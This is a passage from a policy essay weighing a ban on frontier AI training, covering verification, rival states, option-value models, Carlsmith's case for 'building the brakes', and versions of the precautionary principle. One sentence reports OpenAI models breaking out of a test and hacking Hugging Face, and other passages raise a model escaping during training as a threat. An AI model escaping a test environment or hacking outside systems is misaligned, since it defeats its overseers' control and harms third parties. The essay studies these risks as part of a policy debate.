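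On the third step, supporters answer that inspectors can watch machines instead of people. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, offers the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as precedents for checking compliance. The nuclear and chemical treaties are fairly good examples, since inspectors visit particular sites rather than monitor whole populations. The biological weapons treaty is a poor one, because it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. If AI training became cheap, it would be more like biological weapons work, for which a small laboratory can be enough. Inspections could therefore work well while training needs large data centres but become much less reliable afterwards.

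At that point, governments might abandon the ban instead of watching everyone's computers. Barnett accepted that his argument could be read as showing that a long ban is infeasible and so would not lead to tyranny.

There is little evidence for the fourth step. Barnett observed that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans, decades after reunification. This suggests that a dictatorship can have lasting effects, but inspecting data centres is very different from dictatorship. A closer precedent is the power to collect business records, which Congress gave American investigators after the attacks of September 2001. It was due to expire in 2005, but Congress kept renewing it until it lapsed in 2020.

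Barnett agreed that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. He did not think the evidence in 2023 came close to showing that.

### If other countries carry on

A ban in one country may move the work elsewhere. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first. He also thinks that the benefits are great and that AI can be built safely, though he added in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks the size of the risk depends heavily on who builds AI and how carefully. He would slow development, keep restrictions on chip exports and seek an understanding with China on safety.

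Belrose described what might happen if only some countries joined a ban. The researchers least worried about safety would go to work for foreign laboratories, perhaps without leaving home. Governments outside the ban would invest more while they had a chance to get ahead. As they caught up, the countries with the ban would face a deadline for lifting it, whether or not safety research was finished.

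If a ban pushed research abroad, though, some of its other harms would be smaller, because medical discoveries from foreign laboratories might still reach patients everywhere. An effective worldwide ban would cause the full harm of delay, but no rival could get ahead by continuing the research. Opponents therefore cannot count the harms of delay and of losing ground to rivals in full against the same ban.

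People who want an international ban reply that a leader who understood the danger would have no reason to cheat, since superintelligence would kill her own citizens too. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* concedes that a government might still build it if it saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of extinction. For such cases it recommends monitoring, clear threats and, as a last resort, military force, for which it cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

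This answer works only if leaders come to agree about the danger, and even experts do not agree yet. Iran is also a weak precedent for the countries that matter most, because it had no nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war.

Amodei's point about authoritarian states depends on his belief that someone can build AI safely. If nobody can control superintelligence, an authoritarian state would gain nothing by building it first, and racing that state would only bring disaster sooner. A supporter of a ban who rejects Amodei's belief in safe development therefore has little reason to accept the rest of his argument.

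Some critics think a company should stop even if its rivals don't. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down slightly is not enough. He calculates that if control is lost after six more generations, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using each new model for research would add up to only 84 days. He supports a campaign for companies to halt unilaterally and raise awareness of the danger. Such a halt would delay AI very little if competitors ignored it, so most of its value would have to come from persuading them or their governments.

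### What the costs would pay for

Supporters of a ban can accept that it would have serious downsides. If superintelligence killed everyone, about 8.3 billion people would die. A ban that reduced the chance of this by one percentage point would save 83 million lives on average, about as many as the world now loses to all causes in 16 months. By this rough measure, which leaves out people not yet born, someone who expected a reduction of 20 points could accept a delay of more than 25 years, even if superintelligence would otherwise have ended all deaths at once. If they expected only half a point, they could accept a delay of eight months.

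Supporters also doubt that less restrictive measures would work. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, expect case-by-case regulation to fail because scientists and regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model could become. They fear that companies would continue developing AI dangerously, but with official approval. If they are right, the realistic alternative to a ban is a race that is effectively unregulated, which makes the drawbacks of a ban easier to accept.

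Another reason to accept these losses is that humanity could recover some of them. If a ban delayed economic growth by ten years, people could still become just as rich ten years later. A cure that arrived ten years late would still help every later patient, though not those who died waiting. Extinction would leave nobody to recover anything, so many supporters would accept a large and certain loss to avoid even a modest chance of extinction.

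That reasoning works only if the ban ends. If safe superintelligence is possible, a permanent ban would deprive every later generation of its benefits.

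## Waiting, learning and option value

A ban that ends once people know enough gives them time to make a better decision. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Option value is a good reason to consider a temporary ban on frontier AI training, but much of it disappears if the ban never ends.

### The dam and the valley

The classic account is Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A company that leaves a redwood forest standing today can still cut it down next year, but if it clears the forest, nobody alive will see it grow back. Arrow and Fisher showed that people who expect to learn more about the forest's value should be more reluctant to clear it than today's average estimate would suggest, even if they don't mind risk. The French economist Claude Henry independently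 published a similar result the same year.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a dam would be worth 100 if a government built it now and 90 if it waited ten years. The valley it would flood is worth either 40 or 140, with equal probability, and within ten years ecologists will find out which. The valley is worth 90 on average, so a government that had to decide once and for all would build the dam. But if it waits, it can keep the valley if it turns out to be worth 140 and build the dam if it turns out to be worth 40:

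0.5 × 140 + 0.5 × 90 = 115

Without the ecologists' findings, waiting would be worth only 90. The option value is therefore 25, more than the 10 that the delay costs.

The government gets this benefit only if it can act on what it learns. Suppose that after ten years of protection the valley had so many defenders that no government could build there, whatever the ecologists found. Waiting would again be worth 90, and the government should build now. A ban on AI training has the same problem if premise 1 is true and the ban outlasts its reasons.

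### Policies can be irreversible too

Robert Pindyck pointed out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000) that environmental policies, like environmental damage, can have permanent effects. If a government makes power companies install filters and the pollution later turns out to be harmless, the companies cannot get their money back. That unrecoverable cost is a reason to wait, while the risk of permanent damage is a reason to act early, and either can outweigh the other.

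In a 2002 model, Pindyck found that greater uncertainty generally favoured delaying a policy to cut emissions. This was because adopting the policy committed people to a long series of costs, while waiting another year added only one year's emissions.

That reasoning applies to AI if another year of training adds only a little danger, but not if a single training run could produce a system that nobody can stop. A ban on training also has permanent effects, such as the deaths of patients who miss a cure and the loss of specialist teams. Option value therefore favours whichever choice would be easier to undo, which may not be restraint. People who disagree about AI often disagree about which choice would be easier to undo.

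### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described why governments find it hard to decide when to control a technology. While it is new, they can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early twentieth century, which thought the worst problem with cars was dust from untarred roads. When traffic and exhaust fumes became the main complaints, people had already arranged their homes and jobs around driving.

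Governments can sometimes control a technology after it is in wide use. In 1987 they agreed to cut production of CFCs, gases that had been used for decades in refrigerators and spray cans. But chemical companies could make substitutes, and the damage to the ozone layer was gradual enough to leave time for a treaty.

The Collingridge dilemma seems to favour early action on frontier AI, because a few companies now do most of the training and depend on chips that governments can track. But a legislature that acted early would be choosing a ban when it knew least about the technology. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct easily. Releasing a powerful open-weight model does badly by that standard, since nobody can recall the copies. A total ban may also do badly, because people can't observe the benefits that untrained models would have had.

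### When does it matter whether a ban can end?

A simple model shows how the two irreversibilities compare. All its numbers are only an illustration.

Suppose a technology is safe with probability p and otherwise dangerous. If the government permits it and it is safe, people get early benefits b and later benefits B. If it is dangerous, it causes a loss L unless the government stops it in time, which happens with probability s. On average, permitting is worth:

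p(b + B) − (1 − p)(1 − s)L

Under a ban, people avoid the loss but miss the early benefits. They get the later ones only if the technology is safe and the government lifts the ban. If x is the chance that the government lifts a ban on a safe technology, the ban is worth:

pxB

Let the technology be 90 percent likely to be safe, with early benefits of 10, later benefits of 100, a loss of 500 and no chance of stopping it in time. Permitting is then worth 0.9 × 110 − 0.1 × 500 = 49, and the ban is worth 90x. The ban is better only if the chance of lifting it is more than 54 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

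| Assumption changed | Value of permitting | The ban is better if the chance of lifting it is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 54 percent |
| The government has an even chance of stopping a dangerous technology in time | 74 | 82 percent |
| The loss is 1,500 | −51 | Any chance, even zero |
| The government has a 20 percent chance of wrongly lifting a ban on a dangerous technology | 49 | 66 percent |

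In the last row, the expected loss from a mistaken repeal is 0.1 × 0.2 × 500 = 10, so the ban has to be more likely to end when it should. Supporters of a ban tend to stress the danger of a mistaken repeal, while opponents stress a low x.

For a ban on a safe technology to be lifted, somebody has to find out that the technology is safe, and the government then has to act. If each step has a 70 percent chance, the chance of lifting the ban, x, is 49 percent, and the ban narrowly fails the first test in the table. That chance may also fall over time as skills and evidence are lost.

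With the other starting numbers unchanged, reversibility affects the choice only if the loss is between 90 and 990. Permitting is better below 90 even if the ban is certain to end, and the ban is better above 990 even if it is certain to last. If the loss is 500, reversibility matters only when the probability that the technology is safe is between 82 and 98 percent. At 80 percent, even a permanent ban is better than permitting, while at 99 percent, permitting is better than even a ban that is certain to end.

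A larger loss raises and narrows this range. If extinction counts as a loss of 10,000, whether the ban can end matters only to people who think the chance of safety is between 98.9 and 99.9 percent. This suggests that better evidence about how easily bans end would change few minds among those who think extinction is a serious possibility. It would matter more to people who expect AI to cause large but recoverable harm.

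The model leaves out partial bans, how long a ban lasts, and any benefits a dangerous technology brings before the disaster, all of which could change the result. It also needs probabilities, which some people think nobody can sensibly assign to an AI catastrophe.

### Learning by waiting

Economists have built more detailed models of how to regulate a risky technology while people are still learning about it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) describe an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have switched may then be unable to switch back. They assume that people learn about the danger over time, at the same rate no matter how many industries use the new technology.

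In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back. The harm in each of those industries is one to five times the value of its output. By their formula, each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming, to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40.

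The best policy is to let industries switch gradually, starting with those where misuse would do the least harm. The switch should take about 40 years if output from the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them.

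Their formula also implies that no industry should switch for about the first 18 years in the slower case and 9 years in the faster one. The example starts with the new technology no better than the old, so waiting loses nothing at first. The result would support a long moratorium less strongly if the technology were already curing patients.

Acemoglu and Lensman also consider what a government should do if companies bear only part of the harm they cause. Taxes set separately for each industry would work best, but the government might not know enough to set them. A simpler policy bars the technology from the most dangerous industries until a set date and allows it everywhere else. They prove that some version of this partial, temporary ban is better than no regulation. Because the ban covers only uses, companies could still train any model.

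The model is a poor guide to extinction because it counts a disaster as lost output that people can weigh directly against gains elsewhere. Acemoglu and Lensman note that Charles Jones found, in a separate model, that how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth depends heavily on how much they value extra wealth. If extra wealth soon stops making much difference to them, they should accept far less risk.

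### Learning by doing

Joshua Gans reached a different answer in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) by changing the assumption about learning. In his model, harm comes to light only if people use AI, and wider use makes discovering it more likely.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. If it is harmful, it also does damage of 4 in each period in which people use it. The second period counts 90 percent as much as the first. A government that could learn nothing would allow AI only if the chance of harm, m, were below 25 percent. If full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and the government can then withdraw it, allowing AI is worth:

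1 − 4m + 0.9(1 − m)

This is positive for any chance of harm below about 39 percent. Between 25 and 39 percent, allowing AI leads to an expected loss in the first period, but the government should still allow it because what it learns is worth more than that loss.

If nobody can withdraw AI once people have adopted it, the answer depends on what the government would do without any learning. "Optimistic" in this table means that it would allow AI anyway, and "pessimistic" that it would not:

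| How people learn about harm | Use is reversible | Use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if optimistic; a limited trial may be worthwhile if pessimistic |
| In a laboratory, without wider use | No change | Adopt more slowly if optimistic; no change if pessimistic |

The case for a ban therefore depends partly on whether evidence of harm will come from laboratories or from widespread use. Gans thinks laboratories work well for products such as drugs, but less well where the harm depends on how millions of people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once everyone uses it. A ban would delay discovering such harms. With loss of control, however, people might learn of the danger only when it was too late to withdraw the system. Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and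 cyberattacks, from which a society can usually recover.

In a separate working paper, Gans found that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. This approach is weaker for the largest risks, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

Developers can learn some things about a frontier AI model by testing it before release and others by seeing how it is used afterwards. Both require training the model first, so a training ban blocks both kinds of evidence about new models. A rule that allowed training under strict security but delayed release would preserve more of the laboratory evidence than a training ban would. It would suit people who think the danger begins with release, but not those who think a model could escape during training.

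### Limits that move with the evidence

Companies usually know more than regulators about what they are building, and they may be more willing to take risks. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the policy with the best guaranteed result when a regulator doesn't know what a company will learn, or how quickly. They find that the regulator should charge a fixed fee and then let the company develop the technology freely up to a hard limit.

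Below the limit, the company is at least as keen to continue as the regulator, so any evidence bad enough to make the company stop would also make the regulator want it to stop. The limit deals with cases where a long run without accidents leaves the company just confident enough to continue, although a regulator with the same evidence would stop. A tax on each further step does not reliably prevent this, and the damage can be unlimited.

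Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator that is also learning should move the hard limit as its beliefs change, and they say that holding up progress forever would be "a different kind of tragedy". A limit on training computation works roughly this way if officials are willing to raise it, but it becomes a lasting ban if they learn nothing or never act on what they learn.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning by waiting with learning by doing, and assume that nobody can scale the technology back down. The best policy in the worst case is then a cap on how quickly a company can scale it up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Going more slowly has option value because the regulator can then stop at a lower level if bad news comes later. If the regulator is pessimistic enough, the best cap allows no scaling at all, at least for a time.

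They also found that, of the policies with the same guarantee, this is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. A government that promised a fixed ten-year halt might want to end it after three years of good evidence, or extend it after ten years of bad evidence. This advantage depends on the regulator pursuing the public interest. The model does not include officials who fear blame or legislators who cannot muster 60 votes.

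Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 looks premature in hindsight, because later systems had caused no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. A good result also doesn't prove that the risk was worth taking, since it may have been luck. Still, researchers learned things from the newer models that they could not have learned from GPT-4.

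For a halt to have option value, people must also learn fast enough. Gan's minimum halts come from a model of whether a regulator can promise to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the length of delay. In his scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months, and a delay of more than 12 months would let a rival catch up, so developers have at most 30 months. The necessary safety research takes at least 17 months at the productivity he assumes. If it is less than 57 percent as productive as that, no policy can keep both promises.

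Gan proposes doing safety research first and then developing at the normal pace, using the computing power gained since the start to continue the safety work. This works if research is at least about 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers would get nothing for two years and lose 13 percent of the value of five years' service. The figures rest on forecasters' judgments, but they show why a regulator would have difficulty setting an end date before anyone knew how productive the research was.

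### Building the brakes first

A government could also prepare to stop AI development before deciding whether to do so. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues for "building the brakes" in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development. He argues that if there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by slowing down, then having no way to slow down amounts to planning to die in those scenarios. This argument applies even if we don't know whether we are in such a scenario today.

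The brakes would include ways to track chips and inspect data centres, and a regulator able to tell a company to stop. The regulator would not need to build any AI. Carlsmith would make it illegal for a company to take the next dangerous step in development until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards. He compares this to the proof of safety that governments already require for aircraft and nuclear power stations.

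Carlsmith also wants restrictions that can be lifted. He prefers a set of checks at each new level of capability, with a realistic way to pass them, to one long pause. He warns against demanding a formal proof of safety or near-total agreement among experts, because the world faces other dangers while it waits. If those dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of existential catastrophe each year, and safe superintelligence would remove them, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a halt would easily achieve this, but that several decades might not.

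A long halt might fail because secret projects could catch up. Carlsmith calculates that if training methods kept improving at their recent rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leading developer's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years. One with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. A ban would probably slow the improvement in methods, since researchers need computing power to test new ones. But he doubts that governments could verify a ban on research into training methods in one another's countries.

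An international ban could also be hard to lift because an American company might have to give inspectors its most valuable secrets to show that its next system was safe. The American government might refuse to allow this if some of the inspectors could be working for China. Domestic regulators can handle trade secrets fairly well, but Carlsmith sees no equally neutral body between rival powers. In the simple model above, an international ban could therefore have a lower x than a national one, even if every member wanted it to end.

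Rivals may still be more willing to build the means to slow down than people assume. Carlsmith imagines two countries that face a 50 percent risk of extinction if the first builds superintelligence, 60 percent if the second does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the second country races, the first has a reason to race too, since winning reduces the risk from 60 to 50 percent. But if the second holds back, racing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent. Each could therefore prefer to wait as long as it trusts the other to wait, and being able to check on each other would help create that trust. This reasoning, too, applies only to governments that believe in the danger.

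One objection is that a government with the power to stop training will be tempted to use it when it shouldn't. Officials could stop training to punish a company they dislike or protect one they favour, or they could act too quickly after a frightening report. The Commerce Department's rapid order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives this objection some support. But the department withdrew the order after 18 days, and a government without suitable powers might have used a cruder measure that was harder to reverse.

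Carlsmith accepts that the power to stop a technology is worrying in itself, but points out that governments already have this power over many other technologies. He worries more about an international system run by one dominant country, or one that moves all advanced development into a single project, because the people who controlled either could gain enormous power over everyone else.

The simple model gives a rough idea of when the objection should prevail. Permitting the technology is worth 49 in the starting case, and 74 if brakes give the government an even chance of stopping a dangerous technology in time. But brakes may also tempt the government to ban the technology at the outset. If such a ban never ended, the brakes would be worthwhile as long as the chance of a ban was below about 34 percent. If a ban on a safe technology had an even chance of ending, the limit would be about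 86 percent. But if the brakes had only a one in ten chance of stopping a dangerous technology in time, a 9 percent chance of a permanent ban would cancel their benefit.

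## The precautionary principle and rules that only forbid

Calculating option value requires probabilities, and people who disagree about frontier AI often can't agree on any. Supporters of the precautionary principle offer a way to decide without them. The principle is a family of rules about acting before anyone has full proof of harm. The weakest only allow a government to restrict a technology early. The strictest require it to forbid the technology until somebody proves it safe, so a ban can last as long as that proof is missing.

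### What the main versions demand

Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the best-known version of the precautionary principle. It forbids governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment from putting off cost-effective measures merely because they lack full scientific certainty. Governments can still do nothing for other reasons, such as that the available measures would cost too much for what they achieve.

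The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued after a meeting in Wisconsin, goes further. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if some cause-and-effect links remain unproven. The harm doesn't have to be serious or irreversible, and the measures don't have to be cost-effective. The statement also places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. But it requires an open and democratic process that considers every alternative, including no action.

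Rio therefore permits early action, while Wingspread requires it. The burden of proof is a separate matter, because a government with a duty to act could still have to justify each measure itself. *We support the precautionary principle* (2001), the policy of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, makes the proponent prove that an activity is harmless. It repeats much of Rio's wording but leaves out "cost-effective".

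The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes a middle course. Officials must first identify a possible harm and evaluate the evidence as fully as they can. If the risk is still too uncertain to determine, politicians decide whether to act, and they may choose to do nothing. Any measure they take should:

- be proportionate to the level of protection they want
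- not discriminate between comparable cases
- be consistent with earlier measures
- take account of the costs and benefits of both action and inaction
- be open to review as the science develops
- be capable of making somebody responsible for producing the missing evidence.

The Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response to a risk.

Under the strictest version in common use, governments should prohibit activities with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless their supporters can show "no appreciable risk". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes this wording from Richard Stewart in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). If a legislature had some evidence, but no proof, that frontier training is dangerous, Rio's standard would allow it to restrict training. Wingspread's would require it to do something, though tighter security might be enough.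 Stewart's version would require it to ban training until developers show that it poses no appreciable risk.

A ban can make the burden of proving safety impossible to meet. The European Commission points out that the law already treats medicines, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until companies show otherwise, but allows exceptions for tests, so a drug company can run trials. Under a total ban on frontier training, a developer would have to prove the safety of a model it was not allowed to train.

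### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein has no quarrel with the weak versions, since no sensible government waits for certainty before it regulates. He thinks the strong versions are useless because they forbid everything, including bans. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A strong version forbids any course of action that might do serious harm, unless somebody shows that it will not.
2. Permitting a technology might do serious harm.
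3. Banning or restricting it might also do serious harm, because people lose its benefits or turn to something more dangerous.
4. Nobody can rule out harm in either case.
5. The principle therefore forbids permission, prohibition and everything in between.

Sunstein gives many examples to support the third premise. American regulators tried to ban most products containing asbestos, but some of the substitutes also cause cancer. A strict limit on arsenic in tap water could force small water companies to close, and their customers might then dig private wells with more arsenic. A ban on frontier AI training might delay cures or leave the most dangerous work to a less careful country. If either harm is possible, a strong precautionary principle forbids the ban too.

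A defender could reject the first premise by saying that the principle covers only activities and that a ban is not an activity. This removes the contradiction, but deaths caused by the ban would then not count, which would be odd for a principle meant to protect health.

Sunstein also explains why people think the principle offers clear guidance. They notice some risks and overlook others, and they dislike losing what they have more than missing out on gains. The principle then tends to protect the status quo, much as omission bias does. It seems to support a ban while training is legal, but after 20 years of a ban, officials could cite the same principle against lifting it.

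### Replies to the objection

The Rio and Commission versions escape the objection. Rio only forbids using scientific uncertainty as an excuse to delay cost-effective protective measures, and Sunstein calls the Commission's approach "entirely sensible" insofar as it weighs the drawbacks of control. He doubts its rule that health comes before economic considerations, since a tiny health gain would not justify an enormous expense. But these versions leave most of the decision open. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) reports that critics find current formulations too vague to guide decisions.

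Philosophers have tried to find versions that are more definite but still coherent. Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), defends a limited use of maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome. He would use it only when four conditions hold:

- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
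- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

A supporter of a training ban could argue that AI meets all four conditions. The second is the most doubtful, because a patient with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what superintelligence could add, even if a healthy person with a comfortable life cares little. Gardiner's version avoids paralysis, but people will disagree about whether it applies. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes that Gardiner's version captures our intuitions even in the central environmental cases, and doubts that precautionary principles can be ranked from weak to strong.

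In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel argues that precautions must be proportional, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle may not recommend a precaution that it would also forbid. Efficiency means that, among the precautions that pass this test, a government should prefer the one with the least harmful side effects.

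*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a version of the principle that would phase out or severely restrict an activity if a "scientifically plausible mechanism" could make it lead to catastrophe. Uncontrolled superintelligence may well meet that standard. But a national ban arguably meets it too, since it might push the work into secret or careless projects that plausibly lead to the same catastrophe. If so, a government using this version would have to find another precaution, such as an international agreement with inspections, or require stronger evidence of both dangers. If a temporary halt and a permanent ban gave equal protection, the temporary halt would be preferable on grounds of efficiency.

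Sven Ove Hansson and his colleagues gave a similar reply in *Five Charges against the Precautionary Principle* (2002), arguing that governments should apply the principle to their own precautions as well as to the original danger. Hansson later wrote that official versions of the principle are guidelines for handling scientific uncertainty. He said they need to be combined with other principles when top priorities compete, and updated regularly as the science changes. On this view, governments cannot use the principle alone to decide whether to accept the dangers of AI or those of a ban.

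These replies succeed because they require a government to examine the ban as critically as the technology, but none of them answers Sunstein's objection to the strict version of the principle.

### Choosing without probabilities

Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the probabilities or on a model for estimating them. A bet on a coin flip involves risk but not deep uncertainty, because the odds are known. The chance that a future AI system escapes human control is deeply uncertain, because there are no past cases to count and experts' guesses differ widely.

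Two rules for such cases need no probabilities. Maximin compares the worst results. Minimax regret compares the largest regrets, where regret is the gap between the result people get and the best one they could have had. Suppose that permitting a technology is worth 110 if it is safe and causes a loss of L if it is dangerous, while a permanent ban is worth 0 either way:

| | Permit | Permanent ban |
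|---|---|---|
| Result if the technology is safe | 110 | 0 |
| Result if it is dangerous | −L | 0 |
| Worst result | −L | 0 |
| Regret if safe | 0 | 110 |
| Regret if dangerous | L | 0 |
| Largest regret when L is 500 | 500 | 110 |
| Largest regret when L is 80 | 80 | 110 |

If the possible loss is 500, maximin and minimax regret both favour the ban. If it is 80, maximin still favours the ban, but minimax regret favours permitting the technology. Maximin would favour a ban even if the loss were 1 and the benefit a million, which is why Gardiner limits its use so tightly.

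The two rules also differ over whether it matters that a ban can end. Suppose the government is sure to lift the ban if the technology is safe and to keep it if the technology is unsafe. People then miss early benefits of 10 but get later ones of 100, so the ban's largest regret falls from 110 to 10. Minimax regret now favours the ban for any loss above 10, including 80. Maximin's ranking doesn't change, because the ban's worst result is still 0. Someone who relies on maximin therefore has no reason to prefer a ban that can end to one that can't.

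With two options and two possible states of the world, minimax regret gives the same answer as treating the two states as equally likely. So people who think a 50% chance of disaster is absurdly high or absurdly low have little reason to follow it.

Less extreme rules give the worst case extra weight without ignoring everything else. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case, either of which can support such a rule. One is a dislike of unknown odds. The other is the view that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the odds are known, which the paper presents as the better foundation for the precautionary principle. In the example above, a government should choose a permanent ban if it gives the worst case more than 58 percent of the weight when the loss is 80, or more than 18 percent when the loss is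 500.

All these rules depend on which outcomes people list. In the table, a permanent ban can never turn out worse than 0. If a permanent ban might lead to a loss of 600 from a disaster that the technology would have prevented, maximin favours permitting the technology when L is 500.

### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, propose a strict principle that applies only to ruin. They define ruin as a loss from which nobody can recover and which could spread through a whole system, such as human extinction.

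They first argue that a risk of ruin that may seem acceptable once becomes large when it is repeated. Taking a one in 10,000 chance of ruin 10,000 times makes ruin 63 percent likely, and taking it 50,000 times makes it more than 99 percent likely. They also argue that harm that lasts forever is infinite, and that any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm is also infinite. No finite benefit can outweigh it, so they consider it pointless to weigh harms against benefits.

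Taleb and colleagues answer the objection that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis by distinguishing local harm from harm that spreads. A pedestrian who misjudges a road does not kill everyone else. They would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would be local. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops because these can crossbreed with wild plants and nobody can undo the result. They compare the argument that we risk famine without these crops to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money.

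Their paper does not discuss AI, but a superintelligence that escaped human control would fit their definition of ruin at least as well as a crop would.

The argument from repetition assumes that the risk of each attempt does not shrink quickly. If the first attempt carried a 1 percent risk and each later attempt carried half the risk of the previous one, the total risk would never reach 2 percent. People who favour gradual AI development hope for something like this, although more capable systems could just as well make each step riskier than the last.

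The argument faces a harder problem if going without the technology can also lead to ruin. Suppose other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year (the rate in Joe Carlsmith's example), and safe superintelligence would remove them. Without it, extinction is 63 percent likely within 1,000 years and almost certain in the long run. Both choices then have an infinite expected loss, so the argument cannot rank them. The natural solution is to compare their probabilities of ruin, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

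In an example with invented numbers, launching superintelligence today carries a 5 percent risk of extinction. A permanent ban would become the more dangerous choice after about 51 years. A temporary ban that reduced the launch risk to 1 percent would be worthwhile if it lasted less than about 41 years. In this example, the risk of extinction is a strong reason to delay the launch, but it is an equally strong reason not to ban it permanently.

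Taleb and colleagues would probably reject the comparison. They treat the risk from natural dangers as practically zero because life has survived them for 3 billion years, and they would rather remove a man-made danger at its source than fight it with another risky technology. Their reply works well for asteroids but is weaker for engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which are too recent for that record to cover and which governments have not managed to remove. But opponents of a ban would still need to show that superintelligence would reduce these dangers, since it might make them worse.

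### Principles that favour going ahead

Other writers have proposed principles that allow new technologies by default. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and that society should deal with problems as they arise. The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004, under which those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof and governments should count the opportunities a restriction would destroy. More objects that precaution stops people from learning by experiment.

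Learning from mistakes works only if people survive them and can correct them. More's burden of proof also has Wingspread's defect in reverse. If nobody can prove that a system is dangerous before developers build it, a government that waits for proof will act too late. Thierer's exception avoids this problem, but what it permits depends almost entirely on what counts as a compelling case. Someone who finds the warnings about extinction compelling could accept his principle and still support a ban on superintelligence.

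In 2024 Thierer suggested a "learning period" during which American governments would hold off on new AI rules. The House of Representatives passed a stronger measure in May 2025, a ten-year halt on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 that July. The measure was also a moratorium, though it would have restrained state governments instead of developers. If evidence of serious harm had appeared in its second year, Congress would have had to repeal it, with the same obstacles as repealing a training ban.

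### Precaution as a provisional measure

In law, precautionary measures are often provisional. The European Commission wants governments to keep them only while the evidence is incomplete or inconclusive and the risk seems too high to impose on society. Research has to continue, and officials have to re-examine the measures as results come in. The measures have no fixed end date because how long they last depends on what scientists learn.

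Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health makes a similar idea binding. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, interprets it as setting four conditions. A government may adopt a provisional measure only if the scientific evidence is insufficient, and must base the measure on the information available. To keep the measure, the government must seek the information needed for a better assessment of the risk and review the measure within a reasonable time. How long is reasonable depends partly on how hard that information is to get. The European Commission adds that governments should not excuse long delays by citing tight budgets or political priorities.

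Article 5.7 does not cover AI, but a ban on frontier training could follow the same approach. Wingspread requires the people who want to end a restriction to produce the evidence, while Article 5.7 also requires the government that imposed it to look for evidence. A legislature that banned training on these terms would have to pay for safety research or allow controlled tests.

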